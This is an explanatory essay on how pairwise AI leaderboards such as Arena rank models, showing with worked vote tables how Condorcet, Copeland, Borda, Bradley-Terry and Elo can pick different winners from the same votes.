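# How the choice of winner concept changes which model a pairwise leaderboard puts first

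## What does a pairwise leaderboard record, and what could "best" mean?

A pairwise leaderboard ranks AI models by comparing them two at a time. A person, or on some leaderboards another AI model, reads two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The operator combines many of these verdicts into a ranking. This approach suits open-ended tasks, such as making a letter sound friendlier. Unlike most mathematics problems, these tasks have no answer key, so a reader's preference may be the only evidence available.

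Turning the verdicts into a ranking requires deciding what "best" means, which the verdicts don't settle. It can mean the model that a majority prefers to each rival head-to-head, the model that wins most often across all its comparisons, or the model that gets the highest rating from a statistical formula. People who study elections have known since the eighteenth century that definitions like these can pick different winners from the same ballots, and the same can happen when ranking AI models.

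### From a prompt to a published score

The best-known pairwise leaderboard is Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works, and the core of the procedure is still the same.

A visitor to the Arena website types a prompt, which can be about anything because Arena supplies no questions of its own. Two models answer, and the visitor sees the answers side by side without the models' names. A visitor who cannot yet choose between them can continue the conversation with both models. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues chose this format because it is hard to hold a large and varied crowd to one marking scheme, and asking which of two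 answers is better avoids the need for one.

The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. The site then draws new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if it comes before the names appear, and votes from a separate mode in which users choose the two models themselves do not count. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name, since a voter who has read "I am Claude" is no longer voting blind. Voters are unpaid, and Arena tells them that they need not vote if they are unsure.

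Since May 2026 the leaderboard has also counted votes from Arena's ordinary single-model chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In March, Arena began converting a tenth of these chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. The votes from these battles include no ties, because Arena leaves out cases in which the user skips the choice. Arena found that the votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. It corrects for both biases when it calculates scores for the text leaderboard, so a published score reflects some judgement about how to read the votes as well as the votes themselves.

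The score comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that summarizes each AI model's record in a single number. Arena publishes the score with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values, and two kinds of rank. The raw rank orders models by score and allows no ties. The rank spread, which Arena added later, is the range from the best to the worst place a model could hold given every model's confidence interval.

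The table below gives the top ten on the text leaderboard, Arena's ranking for everyday chat, in the week from 23 to 29 November 2026. The figures are from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The words in brackets are the settings the models ran at.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 | ±10 | 4,255 |
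| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 | ±5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 | ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 | ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 | ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 | ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 | ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 | ±8 | 5,842 |
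| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 | ±5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 | ±4 | 64,030 |

Arena (2026) showed the same ten scores on its own page dated 22 November, based on 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Only 26 points separate first place from tenth, and the intervals of the first two overlap, which raises the separate question of whether the lead is real. The lead was smaller in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* for 9 to 15 November, which had Carbon at 1526 and Argon at 1522. In the two weeks between, Argon gained about 8,000 votes. Carbon's count fell by 18, so Arena must have dropped a few votes it had earlier included.

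No model has held first place for long this autumn. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that the lead changed twice in under two months. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September, Argon overtook it four days later, and Carbon then overtook Argon.

These changes matter to people with money at stake. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, observed that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's business of selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put the company's valuation at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Struct lists a betting contract on which company will own the top model on the text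 leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2026.

The terms of that contract had to define "top" exactly. They use rank, with Arena's adjustment for writing style switched off. If models tie on rank, the higher score wins, down to the unrounded decimals. If they are still tied, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins, a rule that guarantees an answer but isn't meant to identify the best model. Most people who cite the leaderboard never define "top" and adopt the definition behind Arena's score.

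### The win table and the winner concept

Leaderboards often disagree because they count different votes. On Arena's leaderboard for front-end web development, IT之家 reported Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in late November with 1822 points and Gemini 4 Carbon only fourth with 1769. Voters there were judging websites, and a model can be better at chat than at building websites. More surprisingly, a single set of votes can have two defensible winners. Separating what the voters supply from what the operator adds helps show how.

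Without Arena's corrections for bias and style, a pairwise leaderboard records how often voters preferred each model in every pair. These counts form the win table, a grid with a row and a column for each model. Chiang and colleagues call it the win matrix, and each entry in theirs is the probability that a person who sees a given pair of models will prefer the second to the first. They note that estimating this probability is a fairly simple matter of averaging. A tie can enter the average as a value between a win and a loss, but it is less clear how to count a "both are bad" vote.

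A real win table is large and unevenly filled. Arena's 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs, so its 9.2 million votes average about a hundred per pair. But Chiang and colleagues describe a system that concentrates votes on pairs of similarly strong models, which take more votes to tell apart. Arena has probably never paired Gemini 4 Carbon with Dolly 2.0, a 2023 chatbot that sits third from the bottom of the list.

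The table also doesn't record how strongly voters preferred an answer. A vote for the first answer looks the same whether that answer was far better or only slightly better. If one model beats another by 90 votes to 10, one can conclude only that most voters agreed on which was better, and the difference may have been trivial. This is easy to forget once the votes have been converted to a score, because a gap of 50 points looks like a measurement of how much better one model is.

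A winner concept is a definition of which model counts as best, given the win table. The table does not supply this definition, so someone has to choose it. Chiang and colleagues discuss the win matrix first and then, under the heading "Picking a score", choose a formula that gives every model a number. They define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher score. This definition of rank would work with any formula that produces one number per model, including total wins or the number of rivals beaten.

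Chiang and colleagues picked Bradley-Terry, which they call a standard choice. Earlier versions of the site used Elo, the rating system from chess, and they say they switched because Bradley-Terry is better for statistical estimation. That is a sound reason to prefer one way of calculating ratings over another, but their account of the change doesn't address whether the model with the highest rating is the one people ought to call best.

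### Five voters and three models

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses an election with five voters and three candidates, A, B and C. The candidates can stand for AI models. Two voters rank A first, B second and C third. The other three rank C first, A second and B third.

Each of these rankings compares A with B, A with C, and B with C, so the five voters supply fifteen votes of the kind Arena collects, five for each pair. On Arena, nobody ranks three models at once, and votes on different pairs come from different people with different prompts. This doesn't affect the win table, which holds only the tallies.

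All five voters place A above B, so A beats B by 5 to 0. Three of the five place C above both A and B, so C beats each of them by 3 to 2. Each row of the table shows how many votes a model won against the model at the head of each column.

| | against A | against B | against C | Total wins | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | – | 6 | 2 |

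Which model won? It is worth settling on an answer before reading on.

Many people will say C is best because it beat both of its rivals. The only direct evidence on whether C is better than A is the comparison between them, in which three out of five voters chose C. Calling A the best would mean telling those voters that the model they like less is better.

But A won 7 of the fifteen comparisons, against 6 for C and 2 for B. Lanctot and colleagues express this as win rates of 7/15 for A and 6/15 for C. Dividing instead by the ten comparisons each model took part in gives A 70% and C 60%, so the order is the same. Every voter also places A first or second, while two of the five place C last. A company that wanted one model for all five people, and worried more about bad experiences than about delighting a majority, might well choose A.

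The two answers differ because of B. C won both its contests by a single vote, while A lost to C by a single vote but beat B by five. Counting contests ignores the size of these margins and puts C first. Counting votes puts A first, because its five-vote win over B outweighs its one-vote loss to C. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model's record against a weak rival should affect how it ranks against a strong one. One can reasonably say no, since everybody already agrees that A is better than B and the only open question is between A and C. One can also say yes, because two voters in five preferred even B to C, and the direct comparison between A and C leaves out that information about C.

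Lanctot and colleagues favor C. They designed their rating method to put a model that beats every other model first, and they describe it as a failure of Elo that it can rank such a model lower, as it does here. But this is a failure only if "best" means beating every other model, which a defender of A does not accept.

More votes could remove nearly all the statistical uncertainty and still leave two candidates for first place. If each of the five voters stood for a million people with the same preferences, C would beat A and B by a million votes each, but A would still lead C in total wins, seven million to six million.

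## Which model wins under Condorcet, Copeland and Borda?

In the five-vote example, C wins under the Marquis de Condorcet's rule and A wins under Jean-Charles de Borda's. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) traces two lasting schools of thought about group decisions to these two men, who were members of the French Academy of Sciences in the late eighteenth century. In 1951, the mathematician Arthur Copeland proposed a third rule, which builds on Condorcet's idea and gives every model a score.

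### Three rules for one win table

All three rules use only the win table. Write N(x, y) for the number of votes that prefer model x to model y. The margin of x over y is N(x, y) − N(y, x), which is positive when a majority prefers x, negative when a majority prefers y, and zero when they tie. In the five-vote example, A has a margin of 5 over B, and C has a margin of 1 over both A and B.

A Condorcet winner is a model with a positive margin over every rival, so C is the Condorcet winner here. Lanctot and colleagues call this a strong Condorcet winner, because a weak one may tie some of its contests. A table can't have two strong Condorcet winners, since each would have to beat the other. It may have none, because majorities can form a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

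A model's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority, plus half a point for each tie. C scores 2, A scores 1 and B scores 0. With m models, a Condorcet winner scores m − 1, and no other model can match that because each has lost to it. Copeland's rule therefore puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

Giving half a point for a tie is a convention. *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) allows any value from 0 to 1, and credits the version with a full point to Ramon Llull, who proposed it in the thirteenth century. The value can affect which model comes first. Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and R ties with P. If a tie earns half a point, P leads Q by 1.5 to 1, but if it earns nothing, P and Q share first place with 1 point each.

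The Borda score is a model's total wins, or the sum of N(x, y) over all its rivals, so A leads C by 7 to 6. If some pairs have more votes than others, the average win rate replaces the total. Borda himself worked from ranked ballots. According to Young and Levenglick, he read a paper to the Academy in 1770 that proposed giving 0 points to each voter's last choice, 1 to the next, and so on. This gives the same totals, because a model's points on a ballot equal the number of rivals ranked below it. A gets 2 points from each of two voters and 1 point from each of the other three, for a total of 7.

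### What the rules keep and discard

Condorcet's and Copeland's rules use only the sign of each margin, so winning a pair with 51% of the votes counts the same as winning it with 99%. Borda's rule also uses the size of the margin. Suppose that one of ten models, P, beats each of the others with 51% of the votes, while another, Q, loses to P but beats the remaining eight with 80%. P is the Condorcet winner and leads Q on Copeland score by 9 to 8. But Borda ranks Q above P, because Q's larger wins over the other eight models raise its average win rate to about 77%, compared with 51% for P.

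This makes Borda's rule sensitive to opinions that seem unrelated to first place. Suppose two of the three voters who put C first in the five-vote example keep C first but now rank B above A. Nobody has changed how they rank C against A or B, but A now beats B by only 3 to 2. A's Borda total therefore falls from 7 to 5, and C takes first place with 6. The Condorcet winner and the Copeland scores stay the same.

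Copeland's rule is sensitive in a different way. If one of the voters who ranked C first in the original votes moves A above C, A beats C by 3 to 2 and the two models swap Copeland scores. Changing one vote out of fifteen therefore moves the Copeland lead from C to A. The Borda order stays the same, although A's lead grows from one win to three.

The rules can disagree only to a limited extent. If every pair has the same number of votes, the average win rate across all models is 50%. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every rival, so its win rate, which determines its Borda rank, is always above average, though perhaps only slightly. A model that loses to every rival has a below-average win rate, so it can never come first.

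The rules also agree on the winner when each answer is either right or wrong. Here, one model beats another on a question if it is right and the other is wrong, and otherwise they tie. The margin between two models is then the difference in their numbers of correct answers. The most accurate model therefore beats every rival and has the highest Borda score, with ties counting as half a win.

This helps explain a result in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026). The paper applied 72 ranking methods to 20 models that had answered each question from four mathematics competitions 80 times. Depending on the competition, between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy. Some of that agreement follows from arithmetic, so it is weak evidence about preference leaderboards, where votes may not be based on a count of correct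 answers.

### The most likely ranking and the most likely best model

The simplest argument for Condorcet's principle, already made for C, is that if any other model is chosen, a majority would have preferred the Condorcet winner.

In another argument, described in *Condorcet's theory of voting* (Young, 1990), Condorcet held that one choice really is best for society, another second best, and so on, but that voters sometimes misjudge them. A voting rule should therefore pick the choice most likely to be best, given the votes.

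Suppose there is a true ranking of A, B and C, and each vote independently agrees with it with the same probability p, greater than one half. If a particular ranking is the true one and k of the fifteen votes agree with it, the probability of getting those votes is pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ. This probability is largest for the ranking that the most votes agree with.

| Possible true ranking | Votes that agree | Votes that disagree |
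|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 11 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 5 |
| A, B, C | 9 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 11 |

The most likely ranking puts C first, though C is not necessarily the model most likely to be best. Condorcet argued that the majority's choice is the most likely to be best, but Young (1988) points out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that this is not strictly true, and that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option.

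The five-vote example shows how that can happen. C is the best model under two of the six rankings, which agree with 11 and 6 votes. A is the best under two others, which agree with 10 and 9. A model's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. If all six rankings were equally likely before the vote and voters are right 55% of the time, A has about a 44% chance of being best and C about 40%. If voters are right 70% of the time, C has a 62% chance and A 37%. The two models are equally likely to be best when voters are right just over 59% of the time.

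The case for C as the likely best model depends on how reliable the votes are. When votes are noisy, a 3–2 result between A and C is weak evidence, and A's 5–0 win over B is useful indirect evidence that A is good. When votes are reliable, the direct comparison matters more. This makes Condorcet's truth argument harder to apply at the top of a leaderboard, where the models are close and voters often split nearly evenly.

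The argument also rests on assumptions that may not hold. One is that there is a true ranking for voters to misjudge, but voters who disagree about how friendly a letter should sound may simply have different tastes, in which case there is no such ranking. Another is that every pair is equally hard to judge, which is implausible because all five voters agreed about A and B but not about A and C.

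Apart from cycles, a common objection to Condorcet's principle is that it ignores the size of each majority. One can reply that the size of a majority doesn't show how much voters care, and that the majority argument needs no assumption about how much they care. But this reply is weaker if the votes are noisy evidence, because a large majority is then better evidence than a small one.

### Copeland's score

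Copeland (1951) proposed his rule in *A Reasonable Social Welfare Function*, a mimeographed paper for a University of Michigan seminar on mathematics in the social sciences. The rule's main attraction is that it satisfies Condorcet's principle and still ranks the models when there is no Condorcet winner. It also takes little computation, since one pass through the win table is enough.

Some evidence suggests that counting beaten rivals, as Copeland's rule does, can predict results well. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, to rank 52,958 human players. They built rankings from most of the games and tested how well each ranking predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors of the voting rules they tried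 and significantly fewer than Elo, while Borda's rule made significantly more than Elo.

That advantage disappeared when Lanctot and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, ran a slightly different version of the test, in which every player in the test games also appeared in the games used to build the ranking. Copeland and Elo both put an average of 8.34 of the 21 pairs of players in a game in the wrong order. Guessing would get 10.5 wrong, so neither was very accurate. Borda's poor result in the earlier test may have little to do with margins. Lanctot and colleagues note, about a different experiment, that Borda gives more weight to entrants that appear more often in the data, and some people play far more Diplomacy than others.

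Critics of Copeland's rule point out that it is coarse. For example, three models in a cycle tie with 1 point each. An operator can break the tie with another rule, such as Borda's, or publish it. Critics also object that a win by one vote earns a full point, which is harder to address. An operator could require a minimum margin, but would then have to choose that margin, and the rule would no longer completely ignore the size of majorities.

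### Borda's average

Borda's rule is useful because it measures average performance. The model with the highest Borda score is most likely to have won a vote if we choose one of its rivals at random, then choose one of the votes between them at random. This is a natural measure for someone who wants a model that usually gives the better answer and has no particular rival in mind. Every vote also counts equally, whereas under Copeland's rule most votes could change without affecting any score.

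The standard objection to Borda's rule is that it can overrule a majority, even when most voters rank the losing model first, as three of the five voters do with C. A supporter of Borda can reply that the rule favors a compromise such as A over a model that divides opinion.

That reply is weaker when the average includes rivals that nobody would use. On a leaderboard with hundreds of old models, a new model gains from beating them soundly, even if users only need to choose among the newest two or three. The operator could leave the old models out of the average, but the choice of which rivals to count can change the winner.

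### When two groups agree

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Copeland's rule has this property, but Borda's does not.

Population consistency requires that if a rule picks the same model for two groups of voters with no members in common, it also picks that model when the groups vote together. Young and Levenglick's definition also covers ties. If the two groups have any winners in common, the combined vote must produce exactly those winners.

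Readers of a leaderboard tend to assume that a model ranked first both by people who write in English and by everyone else will also rank first overall. Borda's rule guarantees this if both groups vote equally often on every pair. A model's overall total is the sum of its totals in the two groups, so a model with the highest total in both also has the highest total overall.

Young and Levenglick cite a theorem that, among ranked-ballot rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, population consistency holds for all scoring rules and no others. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, and may use a second set of points to break ties. Borda's rule is a scoring rule, and so is plurality voting, which gives one point for first place and nothing for the rest.

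In 1974 Young showed that two further conditions leave only Borda's rule. The first is that a lone voter gets their first choice, and the second is that all the candidates tie for first place if every pair of them is tied. The second condition means that a vote for x over y cancels a vote for y over x, whoever cast them. It suits a pairwise leaderboard because the win table records only such votes. Plurality can't be computed from that table, which doesn't show how many people would have put each model first.

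### Why no rule can have both properties

Young and Levenglick proved that no rule for choosing winners can have both Condorcet consistency and population consistency when there are three or more candidates. The result applies to deterministic rules, which never leave the choice to chance.

An example with nine voters in two groups shows why. In the first group, which has six voters, two rank P, Q, R in that order, two rank Q, R, P, and two rank R, P, Q. In the second group, which has three, two rank Q, P, R and one ranks P, Q, R. The table shows how the nine voters split on each pair.

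| Pair | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 4–2 | 1–2 | 5–4 |
| Q against R | 4–2 | 3–0 | 7–2 |
| R against P | 4–2 | 0–3 | 4–5 |

The majorities in the first group form a cycle, so each model beats one rival and loses to the other, and all three tie under Copeland's rule. In the second group, Q beats both rivals and wins outright. Q is the only winner the groups share, so population consistency requires Q to win the combined vote. But when all nine vote together, P beats both Q and R, so P wins under Copeland's rule.

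A rule that breaks the tie in the first group by picking Q still has the same problem. So does a rule that picks P or R, if the letters in the second group are swapped to match. Every model in the cycle has lost to a rival by 4 to 2. The second group can prefer the chosen model to that rival by a single vote, which isn't enough to reverse the loss in the combined count.

Borda's rule avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to pick the Condorcet winner. The cycle in the first group gives each model 6 wins, so the second group decides the result. Across both groups, Q has 11 wins, P has 10 and R has 6. Q wins, although five of the nine voters prefer P to Q.

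The conflict arises only if there is a cycle somewhere. If the same model beats every rival in both groups, it also beats every rival in the combined vote, because the sum of two positive margins is positive. An operator whose groups of voters each have a Condorcet winner can therefore use Condorcet's principle without this problem.

There are two ways around the theorem. One is to return complete rankings instead of winners. Young and Levenglick show that John Kemeny's rule then has both properties. This is possible because population consistency applies to rankings only if the two groups share a whole ranking, which is a much weaker requirement. The other way is to choose the winner at random, as maximal lotteries do by giving each model a probability of winning.

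### An evaluator's choice

Lanctot and colleagues (2023) illustrate the choice with an imaginary pentathlon in which three AI agents, again called A, B and C, compete in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. Speed decides one event and artistic merit helps decide another, so adding up raw scores would make no sense. An evaluator can instead rank the agents in each event and treat the five rankings as votes. The rankings are A > B > C, A > C > B, C > A > B (in two events) and B > C > A.

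| | Events ahead of A | Events ahead of B | Events ahead of C | Copeland score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | – | 2 | 6 |

C finishes ahead of each rival in three of the five events, so it is the Condorcet winner. A and C tie under Borda, and also under plurality because each wins two events. The results match those in the five-vote example except that B now finishes ahead of A once, so A loses the single win that had put it ahead on Borda score.

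According to Lanctot and colleagues, an evaluator who wants Condorcet consistency must choose C. One who prefers population consistency should use a scoring rule such as Borda's or plurality, and accept the tie. Which property matters more depends on how the evaluator will use the result. Someone deciding whether to replace A with C cares mainly about how those two compare, and C was ahead of A in three of five events. Someone combining results from several testing teams has more reason to want population consistency, because it would be hard to explain why an agent that came first in every team's tests did not come first overall.

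Sometimes every voting rule puts the same model first. Lanctot and colleagues applied nine rules to eight game-playing agents on 54 Atari games, and all nine put Rainbow first. They also compared 25 language models on the eight tasks of the AgentBench benchmark, where GPT-4 beat every rival and came first under every rule.

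## Which model do Bradley-Terry and Elo put first?

Arena ranks models by Bradley-Terry score. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, this always gives the same order as Borda's rule, so it puts A first in the five-vote example even though C beat A. Elo, which Arena used for most of 2023, estimates the same kind of score one vote at a time. It tends towards the same order, but its result also depends on which votes come last.

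### From votes to a score

The idea goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Each model x has a score s(x), and the probability that a voter prefers x to y is

P(x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(y) − s(x))).

The odds that x wins are P(x, y) divided by P(y, x), and the natural logarithm of these odds equals s(x) − s(y). Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change any prediction.

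Leaderboards usually publish the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying s by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to this scale. A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 64%, and the 26-point gap between first and tenth place on Arena's list in late November predicts a win rate below 54%. People often call any score on this scale an Elo rating, even if it didn't come from Elo's method. For example, *JudgeArena* (2026), which tests AI models as judges, uses the name for scores fitted with Bradley-Terry.

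Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If the votes are independent, their probability, known as the likelihood, is the product over all pairs of P(x, y)^N(x, y) × P(y, x)^N(y, x). It is easier to work with the logarithm, which is the sum over all pairs of

N(x, y) ln P(x, y) + N(y, x) ln P(y, x).

As s(x) rises, ln P(x, y) changes at the rate 1 − P(x, y) and ln P(y, x) at the rate −P(x, y). If n(x, y) is the number of votes on the pair, the pair's contribution to the log-likelihood changes at the rate N(x, y) − n(x, y)P(x, y), which is x's actual wins over y minus its expected wins. At the maximum, these differences sum to zero over all of x's rivals, so each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this condition to Stephen Fienberg.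 A model that has won more often than its score predicts has too low a score.

A common way to handle ties is to count each as half a win and half a loss. Butler and Whelan point out that this breaks the assumption that every vote has a winner, but say it can work well if the aim is only to estimate strengths.

The maximum doesn't always exist. If a model wins every vote, a higher score always makes its record more probable, so the score grows without limit. In general, the scores are finite only if there is no way to split the models into two groups so that one group won every vote against the other. Butler and Whelan give this condition, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. The five-vote example meets it because A won votes against B, B won votes against C, and C won votes against A. An operator can guarantee finite scores by adding a small penalty for scores far from zero.

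### Why the order is Borda's

Suppose every pair of models has the same number of votes and the fit gives x a higher score than y. Then x has a higher predicted win rate than y against any third model, and a predicted win rate above 50% against y itself, so x has more expected wins in total. In the fit, each model's expected wins equal its actual wins, so x also has more actual wins and therefore a higher Borda score. By the same argument, if x and y have equal scores, they have equal wins.

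Comparing expected wins would work for any formula in which a larger lead always means a higher win rate, as Yamasaki (2026) notes in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*. The step from expected to actual wins is specific to Bradley-Terry's formula. It still holds with the small penalty on scores, because the penalty only adds a term that also rises with the score.

In the five-vote example, A's fitted score is 269 points above B's and C's is 216 points above B's, so A leads C by 53 points. The table compares the votes with the results those scores predict.

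| Pair | Actual votes | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5–0 | 4.12–0.88 |
| A against C | 2–3 | 2.88–2.12 |
| C against B | 3–2 | 3.88–1.12 |

The scores reproduce each model's total wins exactly, but they don't match the win rate for any pair. They give A a 57.6% chance of beating C, although A lost 60% of the votes between them.

The mismatch arises because Bradley-Terry fits three win rates with only two gaps between scores. Under the model, the odds of A beating C must equal the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. The votes from matchups with B imply a large lead for A over C, while the direct votes between A and C imply a small lead for C. The fitted scores are a compromise between the two, and here the matchups with B outweigh the direct comparison.

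More votes in the same proportions would leave the prediction at 57.6%, and it would then plainly be wrong about the contest that decides first place. With only five votes per pair, one could defend the compromise as a sensible use of scarce evidence. The pentathlon from Lanctot and colleagues' 2023 paper provides a check on the Borda result, because A and C tied under Borda there and also got the same Elo rating.

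If voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the model with the highest true score would have a better than even chance against every rival, so with enough votes it would be first under Condorcet, Copeland and Borda. But the formula is restrictive. Fang and colleagues count n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates among n models, and Bradley-Terry must reproduce them all with n − 1 free numbers. For Arena's 427 models, that is 426 numbers for 90,951 win rates.

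Chiang and colleagues define a model's score as whatever the best fit would give if Arena drew every pair equally often, so the formula doesn't have to be true. To estimate that score, they weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that Arena drew that pair. The ideal order they are estimating is therefore the Borda order, although their paper doesn't describe it that way. How well any fit handles unequal numbers of votes per pair is a separate question.

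### Elo and the order of the votes

Arpad Elo designed his system for chess players, whose strength changes over time. Under the version that Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, describe, a model's expected result against a rival is its win probability on the 400-point scale. After each vote, the rating R becomes

R + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the expected result, and K is a number that the operator chooses. The rival's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. A surprising result therefore moves the ratings further than an expected one.

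This example uses only the five votes between A and C, of which C won three and A won two. Both models start at the same rating, and K is 64. The winner of the first vote gains 32 points and the loser drops 32, which puts them 64 points apart. The table shows A's lead over C after each vote.

| Order of votes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C wins three, then A wins two | −64 | −116 | −160 | −68 | +8 |
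| A wins two, then C wins three | +64 | +116 | +32 | −38 | −95 |

Elo puts A 8 points ahead when A's wins come last, but puts C 95 points ahead when they come first. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same five votes puts C 70 points ahead in either order, because it uses all the votes at once.

A smaller K makes the order of the votes matter less. With K set to 1, C finishes about one point ahead in both cases, but the fitted gap is 70 points, so the ratings would need many more votes to reach it. Lowering K therefore makes the ratings steadier, but a new model takes longer to reach its proper place.

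Chess federations accept the order effect because players can improve, and when they do, last month's games measure their current strength better than last year's. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between votes, so there is no reason for the latest vote to count more than the first.

Boubdir and colleagues tested how much vote order affects Elo ratings by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and repeatedly shuffling their order. They varied the better model's true win rate and tried values of K from 1 to 64. Ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. Near 50%, a single order could put the worse model ahead, and a high K made this more likely. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles made the ratings much steadier.

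But averaging did not always rank the models correctly. In a simulation with three models, where A was supposed to be slightly better than B, the average over 100 shuffles with K set to 1 put B 20 points above A. Shuffling can remove the effect of the order of the votes, but it can't correct for a misleading sample of votes or for ratings that have not yet settled.

With a small K and many votes in random order, Elo would come close to Bradley-Terry. Each Elo update is a small step towards scores that make the latest vote more probable. The steps up and down balance only when expected wins match actual wins, which is also the condition for Bradley-Terry scores. In the full five-vote example, Elo would therefore hover around ratings that put A above C, and someone who objects to that result can't fix it by choosing a better K.

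### Arena's change of method

Chiang and colleagues published Arena's first leaderboard in May 2023. It used Elo and put Vicuna-13B first. By December the site had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models, and the group announced that it was replacing Elo with Bradley-Terry.

The leaderboard's operators report that the ratings varied considerably from the start. They looked for a K that would keep the ratings stable while letting new models rise quickly, and eventually settled on shuffling the votes 1,000 times and combining the results. This gave steady scores, but the confidence intervals they calculated from the spread between shuffles were too wide.

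They gave two reasons why Elo was poorly suited to the leaderboard. Elo lets organizers update ratings without seeing every game, which is useful for chess played around the world but unnecessary for a site that holds its whole voting record. Elo also allows a player's strength to change, whereas most language models stay the same. Bradley-Terry uses the whole record at once and assumes that strength is fixed.

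Companies sometimes update a model without changing its public name. Arena had been combining votes on two versions of GPT-4, and when it listed them separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. With a 49-point gap, voters would be expected to prefer the older version 57% of the time. Chiang and colleagues were unsure why the older version scored higher. Users might have preferred it, but the mix of users or the set of rival models could also have changed.

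Chiang and colleagues found that changing the method left the average ratings very similar and the ranks "almost the same". This is unsurprising because shuffling had already removed most of the order effect, and both methods then estimate the same scores. The confidence intervals improved, becoming wider for new models with few votes.

*GenAI Arena* (2024) followed Arena in adopting Bradley-Terry because the order of matches affected its Elo ratings. *am-ELO* (2025) also fits all the votes at once, and adjusts each voter's influence by that voter's estimated ability. These changes make ratings more reproducible, but they don't settle whether a model should rank first when a majority prefers another.

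### Voters with different tastes

If 60% of voters prefer C to A, Bradley-Terry models each voter as having a 60% chance of choosing C. But in the five-vote example, each voter has a fixed ranking, and the win table doesn't show who cast which vote.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied this situation in chatbot training. Developers often collect people's preferences between pairs of answers, fit a Bradley-Terry score to them, and train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The preferences may depend on what the paper calls hidden context, which is anything the score can't take into account, such as who the voter was or what instructions they had.

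Its main theorem shows that the fitted score puts the options in Borda order, whatever the hidden context. The theorem assumes unlimited votes and equal sampling of pairs, and lets each option have any score. The arithmetic is the same as for a leaderboard with balanced votes, but the theorem also shows that when voters differ, the fitted score orders options by their average win rate across all kinds of voter.

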